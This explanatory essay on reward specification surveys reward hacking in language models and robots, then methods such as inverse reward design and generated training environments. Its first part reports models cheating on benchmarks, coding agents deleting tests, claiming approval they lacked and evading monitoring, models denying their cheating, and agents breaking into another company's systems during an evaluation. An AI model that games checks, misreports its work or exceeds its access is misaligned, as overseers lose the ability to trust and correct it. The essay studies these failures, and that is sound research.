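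In December 2026, the four newest results in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* already differed widely. The other figures below come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
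| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A rate of 4.1% could therefore mean that a model cheats occasionally in any kind of task or almost always in one particular kind, and the two cases require different precautions.

Prompt wording is another reason to give small differences in such tables little weight. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* tested OpenAI and Anthropic models on four scenarios and found that their behaviour changed a great deal when the prompt was reworded. Rewording might well reverse the order of two models at 0.8% and 1.1%, but it is less likely to explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

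### What flawed training teaches beyond the flawed tasks

A loophole in one training task could cause problems beyond that task. Developers train models on tests because they want coding skill to carry over to other work, and a habit of cheating might carry over as well.

*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* trained a model on examples of reward hacking that did little harm. The model then also hacked tasks where doing so required serious harm and evading oversight. This does not show that the training affects behaviour unrelated to a score.

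In November 2025 Anthropic reported a wider effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*. The researchers trained a model on invented documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding environments, taken from Anthropic's own training, that they knew were exploitable. Once successful hacks appeared in more than 2% of attempts, the model's scores worsened on all six tests of misaligned behaviour, including some that had nothing to do with programming.

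Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still behaved badly when acting as an agent. Telling it during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting worked better. The model still cheated in nearly every attempt, but misalignment elsewhere fell by at least three quarters. How far the misalignment spread seems to have depended on whether the model treated cheating as a violation or as part of the exercise.

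Interest in such training grew in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The following month, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment, which the blog Astral Codex Ten describes. They trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, including malformed ones, and called the result "Hacker Opus".

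The researchers collected dozens of examples of Hacker Opus hacking, cheating and gaming benchmarks. But it was no worse than the ordinary Opus model on tests of misaligned behaviour that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. However, when the researchers said in the prompt that they would grade the model and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it had otherwise refused to do.

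The two Anthropic studies disagree less than their main results suggest, since bad behaviour in the earlier one also came to depend on the setting. The earlier researchers used documents to give their model knowledge of cheating, and the two teams used different models and tests. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Hacker Opus may have treated cheating as part of passing its training, without having to see itself as a villain. This is a guess, but it fits the earlier finding that permission to cheat limited the spread of bad behaviour. It also fits an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code did not become worse in general if the user needed the code for a security class.

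If the later result holds for other models, most conversations are safer than the benchmark figures suggest. The result is less reassuring for agents doing real work, because much of that work looks graded. A software project usually contains tests, and a sales office has targets and a dashboard.

The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable every day and has seen overconfidence and irritating prose, but none of the elaborate cheating reported on benchmarks. His related theory is that quick habits such as writing style carry over from training to ordinary use, while planned pursuit of a score does not. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, instead attributes the difference to the type of grader. As Astral Codex Ten understands his comment, a model can hack an automatic test but can only flatter or try to sway a judge with a rubric, and it correctly treats a human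 user like such a judge.

One person's experience cannot rule out rare misbehaviour by agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe evasion of monitoring about as often. Some agents deleted or disabled tests without saying so, and some claimed approval they had not received. At a rate of 2%, a user has a 36% chance of seeing no severe misrepresentation in 50 sessions, even if every case is easy to notice. The 2% rate is lower than many benchmark rates, but the benchmarks measure different behaviour, so the comparison does not show how much less agents cheat outside tests.

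### Does exact specification still matter?

The agent that steered the boat in CoastRunners had no concept of a race, but a modern language model can explain what the owner of a billing program wants, including much that the instructions leave out. If the model already understands the goal, developers may no longer need to specify it exactly.

By 2025 there was evidence that failure to understand what users wanted was not the main obstacle. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited faults in scoring code or subverted the task instead of solving it. When METR asked the models about such strategies, they disavowed them, and their answers showed they could tell users did not want this behaviour.

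Reinforcement learning rewards that understanding only if it affects the score. If an honest repair passes the billing tests 30% of the time and a shortcut passes 90% of the time, training favours the shortcut, even if the model can describe an honest repair. In Wang and Huang's terms, the model may correctly represent the true importance of every quality while λ, the evaluation's influence on the model, stays close to 1.

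Training may also change how a model describes its conduct. Axios reports that in the AI Security Institute's tests, models often did not admit to cheating and described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. These tests differed from METR's, so the results do not show a decline since 2025, but they do make a model's answers about cheating a weak guide to what it will do.

Stating the goal does help. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22. That was still below the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned without being told the goal. They conclude that unclear instructions were not the main problem, but they compared two different models, so the remaining gap may show only that the Instruct model was worse at following a track on a grid.

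The best evidence for the objection is that some recent models rarely cheat. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in 0.8% of runs, even though Gray Swan's scenarios give it the opportunity, then something other than the wording of each task is restraining it. Developers cannot anticipate every loophole, so a model that usually doesn't exploit loopholes is an improvement over one that has to be prevented from doing so.

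But Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash could presumably also explain that a user does not want them to cheat, yet they cheated in more than half of their runs. Knowledge of human intentions therefore cannot account for most of the difference between the models. Training is a more likely cause. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* credits improvements in that earlier version of Astra to changes in training, ranging from the initial training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, that version was flagged roughly half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

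A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than elsewhere, which OpenAI lists as a limitation of its results. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so models are unlikely to have memorised them, but a model can still recognise that it is being tested. Hacker Opus behaved worse when it saw a grader, so recognition can either raise or lower the measured rate.

For the billing program, a developer can probably rely on a good model not to interpret "charge nobody twice" as "charge nobody", which saves many lines of instructions. The developer still needs to check what the tests reward, because each round of training on a faulty test strengthens whatever behavior passed it.

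## Using several environments to find out what the designer meant

Designers of robot rewards also work by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) includes accounts from the researchers behind eight publications on self-driving cars. All eight groups had adjusted the weights or terms of a reward until the car drove acceptably. A reward written this way works in the situations the designers tried, but it may fail in others.

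A person can often guess where such a reward will fail. Someone who knew that the peg count was written for a bare tabletop would not conclude that its designer did not care about vases. Several research groups have tried to enable machines to make the same inference.

### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about the intended objective, and as reliable only for the environments that the designer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

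P(w′ | w, M) ∝ exp(β w·φ)

- w is the list of true weights, which state how much the designer cares about each feature of the world, such as the number of grass cells that the robot crosses.
- w′ is the list of weights that the designer wrote.
- M is the training environment.
- φ is the list of average feature totals that a robot produces in M when it follows w′, so w·φ is the true value of its behaviour.
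- β measures the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer writes a reward at random, and at a high β almost always writes one of the best.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights:

P(w | w′, M) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the probability of those weights before anyone sees the written reward. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

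Suppose a robot can reach its target by crossing either six cells of dirt or four cells of grass. Each dirt cell costs 1, and the true cost of a grass cell is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The designer writes 3 for grass, so the robot takes the dirt route at a cost of 6. If the designer had written 1, the robot would have crossed the grass, at a total cost of 12 if the true cost per cell is 3, or 4 if it is 1. With β = 1, the probability that the designer writes 3 is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹²), or over 99%, if the true cost is 3, and e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴), or about 12%, if it is 1. Given that the designer wrote 3, the probability that the true cost is 3 is therefore about 89%.

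Suppose the robot may later encounter lava, and the true reward for a lava cell is −5, 0 or +5, with equal probability. The training map has no lava, so φ contains no lava whatever reward the designer writes. The written reward is therefore equally likely under all three values, and each keeps its probability of one third.

On a new map, the direct route crosses four cells of dirt and two of lava, while a detour crosses eight cells of dirt:

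| True reward for a lava cell | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +5 | 6 | −8 |
| Average of the three | −4 | −8 |
| Worst of the three | −14 | −8 |

If the written reward gives lava a weight of 0, a robot that follows it literally drives through the lava. So does a robot that maximises the average of the plausible rewards. Because uncertainty alone does not make the robot cautious, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it plan for the worst reward in a sample of plausible ones, and it then detours around the lava. They acknowledge that it would also avoid the unfamiliar cells if they were gold.

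Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every feature can otherwise change which of two routes ranks higher. If the starting position always counts as zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. In the tests, the robot's average behaviour in training worked best as the reference point.

The tests used small grid maps. The training maps contained only dirt, grass and targets, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. The cautious robot entered the lava less often than the literal one. In another test, two sensors agreed about every cell during training, but one later classified lava as the target. Training could not show which sensor the designer meant the robot to trust, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors detected.

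The robot could avoid lava even when nobody had defined a lava feature. In this version, it received 50 numbers for each cell, and their pattern depended on the terrain. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because lava cells then sometimes looked like targets.

### A separate reward for each environment

Adding training environments rules out more of the possible rewards, but it also makes the designer's job harder. A weight that corrects the robot's path in the kitchen may spoil it in the hall. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and combine the results:

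P(w | w′₁, …, w′ₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(w′₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(w′ₙ | w, Mₙ)

Each factor measures how well the true weights w explain the reward written for one environment. The formula does not average the written numbers. The reward for a hall with a vase in it might give people a weight of zero, but this is no evidence about their true weight, because there were no people in the hall.

Suppose the hall reward sends the robot on a three-metre detour around the vase. Passing close to a vase must then be worse than travelling three extra metres. In the living room, another reward makes the robot pass close to a vase to keep away from a person, so disturbing the person must be worse than passing close to the vase. Together, the two rewards give an order of priorities that neither gives alone, with people first, vases second and travel distance last.

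Ratner and colleagues tested the method with people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. In one study, 30 participants moved sliders to set the costs of different terrains on five grid maps. In another, 60 participants set four weights for a simulated robot arm, which had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Every participant wrote both a separate reward for each environment and a single reward for all of them.

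Averaged over the two studies, designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time than designing a single reward and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Regret is the gap between the best possible score in an environment and the robot's score there. Participants also found the separate method easier. Some of the improvement could have come from the Bayesian formula, so the researchers also applied a version of it to the single rewards. This helped, but the separate rewards still had lower regret.

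In further tests on grid maps, the advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two, the trade-offs were easy under either method, and with all five, the designer still had to consider everything at once. The time saved was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

In all these studies, the researchers showed participants the path the robot should take to keep personal taste out of the comparison, but this removed a large part of a designer's work. The participants had to translate a known path into weights, whereas a homeowner must first decide how far out of its way a robot should go to avoid a vase. The homeowner might also decide differently for different rooms, and then no single set of true weights would fit.

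### Choosing the next test

A designer cannot try every environment, so the choice of which to try matters. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have the system propose the next one. It looks for an environment where the plausible rewards disagree about what to do, so that the designer's answer will rule some of them out. For each candidate environment M, it estimates the information gain:

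gain(M) = H(w | answers so far) − expected H(w | answers so far and the answer for M)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Three equally likely values for lava have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. On the map with the direct route and the detour, a designer who makes no mistakes will choose the detour only if lava is worth −5. This choice has a probability of one third and leaves no uncertainty, while choosing the direct route leaves two possible values, or 1 bit of entropy. The expected remaining entropy is therefore 0.67 bits, and the expected information gain is 0.92 bits. A maze of only dirt and grass gives no information about the value of lava, even if it is far harder to cross.

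He and Dragan used a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road, with two other cars and two traffic cones in varying positions. They compared their method with choosing roads at random and with choosing the most difficult roads, meaning those with cars and cones close by. With simulated designers, their method led to lower regret than the other two. They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. The roads their method proposed again led to the best results, with the fewest violations of seven rules, such as those on collisions and leaving the road.

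Some of the most useful roads looked easy. On one with only two other cars, the current reward made the car crash. The difficulty measure was based only on distances, not on what the designer had already corrected, so it kept selecting similar crowded roads that earlier revisions had probably dealt with. The information-gain method also found roads where the car narrowly missed another vehicle without breaking any of the seven rules. A search for rule violations would not have found these.

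These tests favoured the method in one respect. The roads used to measure final performance came from a narrower range of car positions than the roads available during design, so none of them contained anything that, like lava, was missing during design. The system cannot propose a situation that the developers left out of their simulator.

### When several rewards fit the same choices

A designer's answers may fit several possible rewards even when she makes no mistakes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a flight-booking program whose designer dislikes stopovers and overnight flights. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right flight, a $7 non-stop one. By then she has penalised price and stopovers. She has not penalised overnight flights, because the program never wrongly chose one, so it later buys a cheap overnight flight.

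They address this by offering the designer a small set of rewards, none of which has to lead to the best flight. In the example, she chooses between a reward that selects a $6 overnight flight and one that selects an $8 daytime flight. Choosing the second reveals that she dislikes overnight flights, which had not been apparent from the $7 flight. The method often recovered the true reward in experiments, but the designers were simulated and followed the same formula that the method used to interpret their answers.

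The problem also affects inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards can fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. For example, demonstrations in one environment cannot reveal whether someone has added a potential to the reward, because this does not change the best policy.

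Demonstrations from a second environment can distinguish between rewards that explain the behavior in the first equally well. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant. Their proof assumes that the demonstrator chooses better actions more often but not always, so the frequency of each choice also gives information about the reward.

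Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which environments to choose, using 100 small mazes and a simulated expert. When they chose the most informative maze each time, 20 demonstrations matched the result of 100 spread evenly over the mazes. The method often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. These unsolvable mazes were useful because the expert wandered at random in them, which showed that it had no preference among the ordinary cells.

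### Asking about imagined outcomes

All these methods need a robot, a simulator or some other model of the environment to show what a reward leads to. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (September 2026) tried to do without one in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. In their method, two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first discuss the task and write a short list of features as code. For a pandemic, these might include the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown.

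The system then generates imaginary outcomes by choosing a total for each feature from a plausible range. It presents pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features, again favoring pairs that the remaining rewards rank differently. It calculates the weights from the answers. An imaginary outcome may be physically impossible, such as a strict lockdown that has no effect on infections, but a preference about it can still show how much each feature matters.

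The researchers tested this on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks from Pan and colleagues, with two possible goals for each. They ranked 500 real trajectories by the learned reward and by the true reward, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For an insulin goal that put health first, the method scored 0.85 when a language model answered the questions from a realistic written description of the goal. A language model that wrote a reward directly from the same description scored 0.27. But for a traffic goal that combined speed, safe gaps and smooth driving, the method did worse than direct writing, which also scored only 0.27.

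In a separate test, the answers came from the true reward instead of a language model, and the method again did well overall. But the researchers had to translate the true reward into the new features, and they fitted that translation to the same trajectories they used for evaluation, which may have made the result look better than it should. No human answered any of the questions, so it is still unknown whether people can judge outcomes that could never happen.

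### Mistakes and missing features

The formula behind inverse reward design allows for designers who sometimes choose badly, but it treats their errors as random, and real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly. In the grass example, one written reward made a true cost of 3 about 8.4 times as likely as a cost of 1. If three similar maps each produce the same answer, the method of Ratner and colleagues multiplies the evidence, and the probability that the cost is 3 rises from 89% to 99.8%. But if the designer has misunderstood what the grass slider does, all three answers repeat one mistake, and the method has raised the probability of a wrong answer.

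A missing feature is harder to handle because it leaves no uncertainty for the system to detect. The robot in the 50-number experiment could avoid lava because its readings for lava were unusual, even though nobody had named it. But suppose the house robot has no microphone and no other way to represent noise. Every reward it considers then gives a noisy route and a quiet one the same value. Worst-case planning gives the robot no reason to be quiet near a sleeping baby, and a test in the baby's room has no more expected information gain than the same test in an empty room.

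The method by He and Dragan lets a designer add a feature partway through and reinterprets all the earlier rewards with the new feature included. But the designer has to notice that a feature is missing, for example when the robot wakes a baby.

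## Letting varied, competitive or generated environments shape behaviour

Besides testing a reward in several environments, a designer can look for environments in which a simple reward is enough. Suppose the foraging robot keeps driving into obstacles. The designer could add a penalty for collisions, or could put the pegs behind obstacles and keep counting the pegs at the nest. The second method does not require the designer to know how a good robot steers. But surroundings influence what the robot learns only if they affect its score, as the obstacles do here by changing the count.

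### Starting near the end of the task

Nelson and colleagues describe two projects in which a robot with a gripper had to pick up a peg and drop it outside the arena. One used an extremely complex scoring procedure that allowed only one strategy: wander until the sensors detect a peg, pick it up, drive to the edge and let go. The resulting controllers succeeded in over 90% of attempts, both in simulation and on a real robot.

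The other project, which used only a simulated robot, scored nothing but speed:

F = t_max − t_finish

Here t_max is the time allowed and t_finish is the time at which the robot completes the task. The experimenters kept this score throughout and changed the starting conditions:

| Stage | Generations | Where the robot starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | With the peg already in its gripper |
| 2 | 400 | With the peg directly in front of its gripper |
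| 3 | 100 | At a random position in the arena |

After the third stage, the best controllers could perform the whole task in simulation.

Starting near the end of the task avoids the bootstrap problem. If finding, gripping, carrying and releasing a peg each have a one-in-ten chance, as before, a random controller completes the task once in 10,000 trials. If the peg starts in the gripper, the controller only has to carry and release it, so it succeeds once in 100 trials, and a population of 100 will soon contain a success. Once the population can carry and release pegs, it only has to learn to grip them, and after that to find them.

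The stages contain information about how to do the task, even though the score does not. Nelson and colleagues point out that the experimenters had to know a workable solution to choose the stages, and that it is unclear how much this choice shaped the result. For example, controllers that spend their first 100 generations holding a peg may never evolve to push pegs out of the arena instead. Another team compared staged evolution with evolution in a single environment and found no clear advantage for either, but its results were too weak statistically to support a general conclusion.

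### Varied terrain

Designers can also mix easy and hard conditions from the start. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) trained a two-legged walker that could not move sideways, a four-legged robot and a humanoid on simulated obstacle courses. A program generated a new course for every attempt, with hurdles, gaps, walls, rough ground, or platforms to jump on or crouch under.

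The reward was mainly for forward speed, with a small penalty for effort and a few terms for particular bodies, such as a bonus for the humanoid at every step on which it had not fallen. The researchers did not adjust these terms to encourage particular movements, but the two-legged walker still learned to crouch under platforms and jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself. The four-legged robot learned which obstacles to climb and which to walk around.

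Suppose a walker earns a reward of 1 for each metre it travels along a 50-metre course, and a hurdle blocks the way after 10 metres. A walker that cannot jump earns at most 10, while one that can jump may earn 50. The extra 40 acts as a reward for jumping high enough at the right moment. On flat ground both walkers could earn 50, so the same reward would not encourage jumping.

Simulated walkers are known to behave very differently after small changes to their reward. Heess and colleagues suggest that this may be a kind of overfitting, in which a learner settles on an odd gait that happens to work in one setting. Such a gait works less well on varied terrain. In their tests, policies trained on hurdles sometimes coped much better than those trained on flat ground when the researchers changed the friction, tilted the ground, added rubble or altered the strength of the robot's joints.

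The order of the obstacles mattered too. A walker has to clear a hurdle by chance before it can learn from doing so, which is very unlikely if every hurdle is tall. The walker improved faster on courses whose hurdles gradually increased in height than on courses that mixed high and low hurdles at random. Both this comparison and the friction tests used representative policies, so they give little idea of how much the effects vary between runs.

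Heess and colleagues do not claim that a varied environment is sufficient. The humanoid, which can move in 28 independent ways, tended to exploit loopholes in the task definition or get stuck in ungainly gaits. Its results varied considerably between runs with identical settings, and they also depended on the reward and the rule for ending an attempt. The researchers tried one rule based on the distance between the head and feet, and another based on the head's height above the ground. They still obtained several good humanoid policies for each terrain, but they had to judge by eye which gaits looked acceptable.

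### Hide-and-seek

An opponent can keep improving, so a competitive task can keep getting harder without the designer changing it, unlike an obstacle course. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, tested what behaviour this could produce with a simple reward in a simulated game of hide-and-seek.

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers among walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Players can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers cannot move and neither team receives a reward. At each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders receive 1 if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers receive the opposite. Neither team is rewarded directly for using a box or a ramp.

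Six phases of play emerged:

| Phase | New behaviour | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | After about 25 million games |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | About 75 million games later |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the playing area and lock them | About 10 million games later |
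| 5 | Seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter | After 380 million games in total |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a shelter | Later still |

The reward stayed the same, but each new strategy changed what the other team had to do to earn it. The seekers had little use for ramps until the hiders had shelters, and the hiders had no reason to lock up the ramps until the seekers used them.

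Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth phase to be the last. Players can ride a box because the simulator lets them push themselves along even when they are not touching the ground, and a box that a player is holding moves too. The paper lists box riding among the six emergent strategies, but its discussion also gives it as an example of players exploiting small inaccuracies in the environment. The right description depends on whether the designers meant players to be able to push themselves through the air, and that cannot be determined from the reward.

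Other exploits were unwanted. Some hiders stayed out of sight by shielding themselves with boxes and running out of the playing area, which defeated the purpose of the game. Players also exploited errors in the simulated physics. To keep players inside, the designers set a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. A hider that stays out of sight for all 144 scored steps earns a reward of 144, so the penalty would deter it if applied at every step outside, but not if applied only once.

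Competition has also produced surprises in environments with stricter rules. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, an AlphaGo researcher, on a famous move that AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Go players learn to play this kind of move only on the third or fourth line of the board, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth, which helped it win the game. The move was legal, whereas in hide-and-seek only the simulated physics and the penalty limited the players, so an unexpected strategy could also be one that the designers would have forbidden.

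A competitive score is also a poor measure of progress. If a team's reward stays level, it may have stopped learning or may be improving as fast as its opponents. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all.

Competing populations can also keep changing without getting better. Nelson and colleagues describe an experiment in which predator and prey robots evolved together and were scored only by how long the prey avoided contact. Both populations became basically competent within about 25 generations, then cycled between better and worse performance. This can happen when strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The experimenters reduced the cycling with a "hall of fame", which keeps successful opponents from earlier generations for later tests.

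Baker and colleagues also tested whether the hide-and-seek players could use their skills on other tasks. They gave the players five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and compared them with networks that started from scratch or had learned by exploring. The players did slightly better than both on three tasks. When the task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than the networks that started from scratch, despite having built shelters in millions of games. The researchers suspect that the skills were too entangled with the rest of the network to reuse easily. So even an impressive behaviour may depend heavily on the environment that produced it.

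### Generating environments of the right difficulty

Many tasks have no opponent that keeps raising the difficulty as it improves. A program can instead generate environments for these tasks, but it needs a way to choose which environments to use for training.

Liu and David (2026), in *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, ask an expert for the hardest environment and then evolve variants of it. In their test task, a fire engine has to cross a square grid from the top-left corner to the bottom-right without entering a burning cell. A mutation might turn a burning cell into road. The algorithm selects groups of maps that cover a wide range of difficulty, which it calculates as

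difficulty = 1 − (paths without fire) / (all paths)

counting only paths that go right and down. A grid of four by four cells has 20 such paths, so if fires block half of them, the difficulty is 0.5.

On an eight-by-eight grid, the method produced a sequence of six maps, with the expert's map as the hardest. A learner that trained only on the hardest map for 300,000 steps never reached its goal in 3,000 test episodes. A learner that trained on the three hardest maps in order, for 50,000 steps each, succeeded every time with half as much training. Training on only the two hardest maps was not enough.

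Liu and David also compared the generated sequence with 30 random sequences of six maps. With 50,000 steps per map, the generated sequence again led to success every time, while the random ones had an average success rate of 47%. Sorting each random sequence by calculated difficulty did not help, as the average was then 43%. The spacing between levels may therefore matter as much as their order, although the experiment tested only one generated sequence.

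The difficulty formula was sometimes misleading. The third map had only three fires and a calculated difficulty of 0.48, but a learner that trained on it alone could not earn a positive reward. Learners did earn positive rewards on the fourth and fifth maps, which had higher calculated difficulties.

The learner's own results give a more direct measure of difficulty. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, select environments by regret, the gap between the best possible score and the learner's score. Three mazes show why they do not simply look for low scores:

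| Maze | Best possible score | Learner's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is next to the start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Walls surround the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A long route leads to the goal | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The learner would gain nothing from more practice on the trivial maze or the impossible one, and both have zero regret. A generator that minimised the learner's score would choose the impossible maze, while one that maximises regret chooses the maze with the long route, where the learner could still improve.

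Regret also provides a way to choose between policies when nobody knows which environment they will face. The minimax-regret rule chooses the policy whose largest regret in any environment is as small as possible:

minimise over π: max over θ of [best score in θ − score of π in θ]

Here π is a policy and θ is an environment. Suppose that 98% of randomly generated environments are open rooms, 1% are mazes, and 1% have a goal that nobody can reach. One policy hurries straight ahead and gets lost in mazes, while another searches more carefully and takes slightly longer. If these are the only two policies available, they compare as follows:

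| | Hurrying | Searching |
|---|---|---|
| Score in an open room | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Score in a maze | 0 | 0.95 |
| Score when the goal is unreachable | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Training on random environments favours a policy that hurries over one that searches, because mazes are rare. Comparing their lowest scores does not separate them, since both fail when the goal is unreachable. Minimax regret favours the policy that searches. Dennis and colleagues prove that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret will select such a policy. The proof requires the gap between success and failure to be larger than the differences among successes or among failures.

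In practice, nobody knows the best possible score in a new maze. Dennis and colleagues therefore estimate it with a second learner, in a method called PAIRED:

1. A generator builds a maze by placing the learner, the goal and then one obstacle at a time.
2. The main learner, called the protagonist, and a second learner, the antagonist, each attempt the same maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret by subtracting the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score.
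4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the generator and the antagonist to increase this difference and the protagonist to reduce it. The generator then builds another maze.

Using the antagonist's best attempt makes the regret estimate more accurate. Suppose both learners solve a maze half the time and success is worth 1. The protagonist could improve by 0.5, but the difference between the two averages is zero. If the antagonist makes four attempts, at least one succeeds with probability 15/16, or about 0.94, so the estimated regret is about 0.44 on average.

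The difficulty rises as the protagonist improves. If quicker solutions earn higher rewards, the antagonist might score 0.9 in a short maze and 0.5 in a long one. While the protagonist fails in both, the generator gains more by building the short maze, but it gains more from the long one once the protagonist has mastered the short one.

PAIRED's protagonist attempted mazes designed by people, without further training. It solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and another in 18%. A learner whose generator tried only to lower its score solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and a learner that had practised on random mazes solved neither. Each figure comes from 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs. PAIRED did clearly better than the alternatives on these mazes, but its learners still failed most trials.

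The antagonist's score is an imperfect substitute for the best possible score. If a maze has a solution but neither learner can find it, the estimated regret is zero, so the generator gets no more reward for building it than for building an impossible one. Both learners must also face the same conditions. If the generator could choose a separate starting position for each, it could put the antagonist beside the goal and the protagonist far away, which would increase the difference between their scores without revealing any weakness in the protagonist. Minimax regret is guaranteed only if training reaches an equilibrium in which the generator and antagonist have together found their best response to the protagonist. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training with several learners may not converge.

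Maximising regret can also reveal that a learner has acquired the wrong goal. Suppose the nest is in a corner of every training room. A robot that always takes its pegs to the corner scores perfectly but fails when the nest is somewhere else, a problem known as goal misgeneralisation. A generator that can move the nest can increase regret by doing so, because an antagonist that looks for the nest will then outscore this robot.

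This works because the score depends on where the nest is. A robot that breaks a vase but delivers as many pegs as possible has no regret under the peg count. Adding more vases to the generated environments will not make breaking them count as a failure. Generated environments can therefore help a learner achieve the written objective more reliably, but they cannot correct for anything the objective omits.

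### Survival in place of a score

Researchers can also drop the written score and let robots pass on their controllers for as long as they survive. Nelson and colleagues calculate that if robots "died" only when they physically stopped working, a population of 50 that lost half its members in each of 100 generations would lose 2,500 robots in total. Such experiments therefore have to take place in simulation. But many simulations define survival by an artificial measure, such as the energy or food an agent has gathered, which is again a kind of score.

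One team used virtual energy in a population of eight real robots. A robot gained energy when it reached a light and lost some when it broadcast its genes (the numbers that define its controller) to the others. Its energy level affected the chance that it would broadcast its own genes or accept another robot's. There were no fixed generations. Improvement levelled off after about 100 minutes, by which time the robots had evolved several ways of approaching the light.

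The experimenters had still decided what earned energy and how much. Otherwise, they would have had little control over what evolved. For example, foraging robots that survive by keeping their batteries charged might stay beside the charger and never touch a peg. To make them useful, the owner could install a charger that provides five minutes of power for each peg that arrives at the nest.

But rewarding each delivered peg with electricity brings back the peg count, so a robot can again gain by delivering the same peg twice. With several robots in the arena, stealing pegs from the others might be easier than finding new ones. Nelson and colleagues argue that fitness for a specific task is in many ways at odds with survival in a complex environment. Researchers studying adaptation in general may welcome letting robots survive however they can, but anyone who wants a robot to tidy a house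 has to give up that freedom.

### What the designer still has to specify

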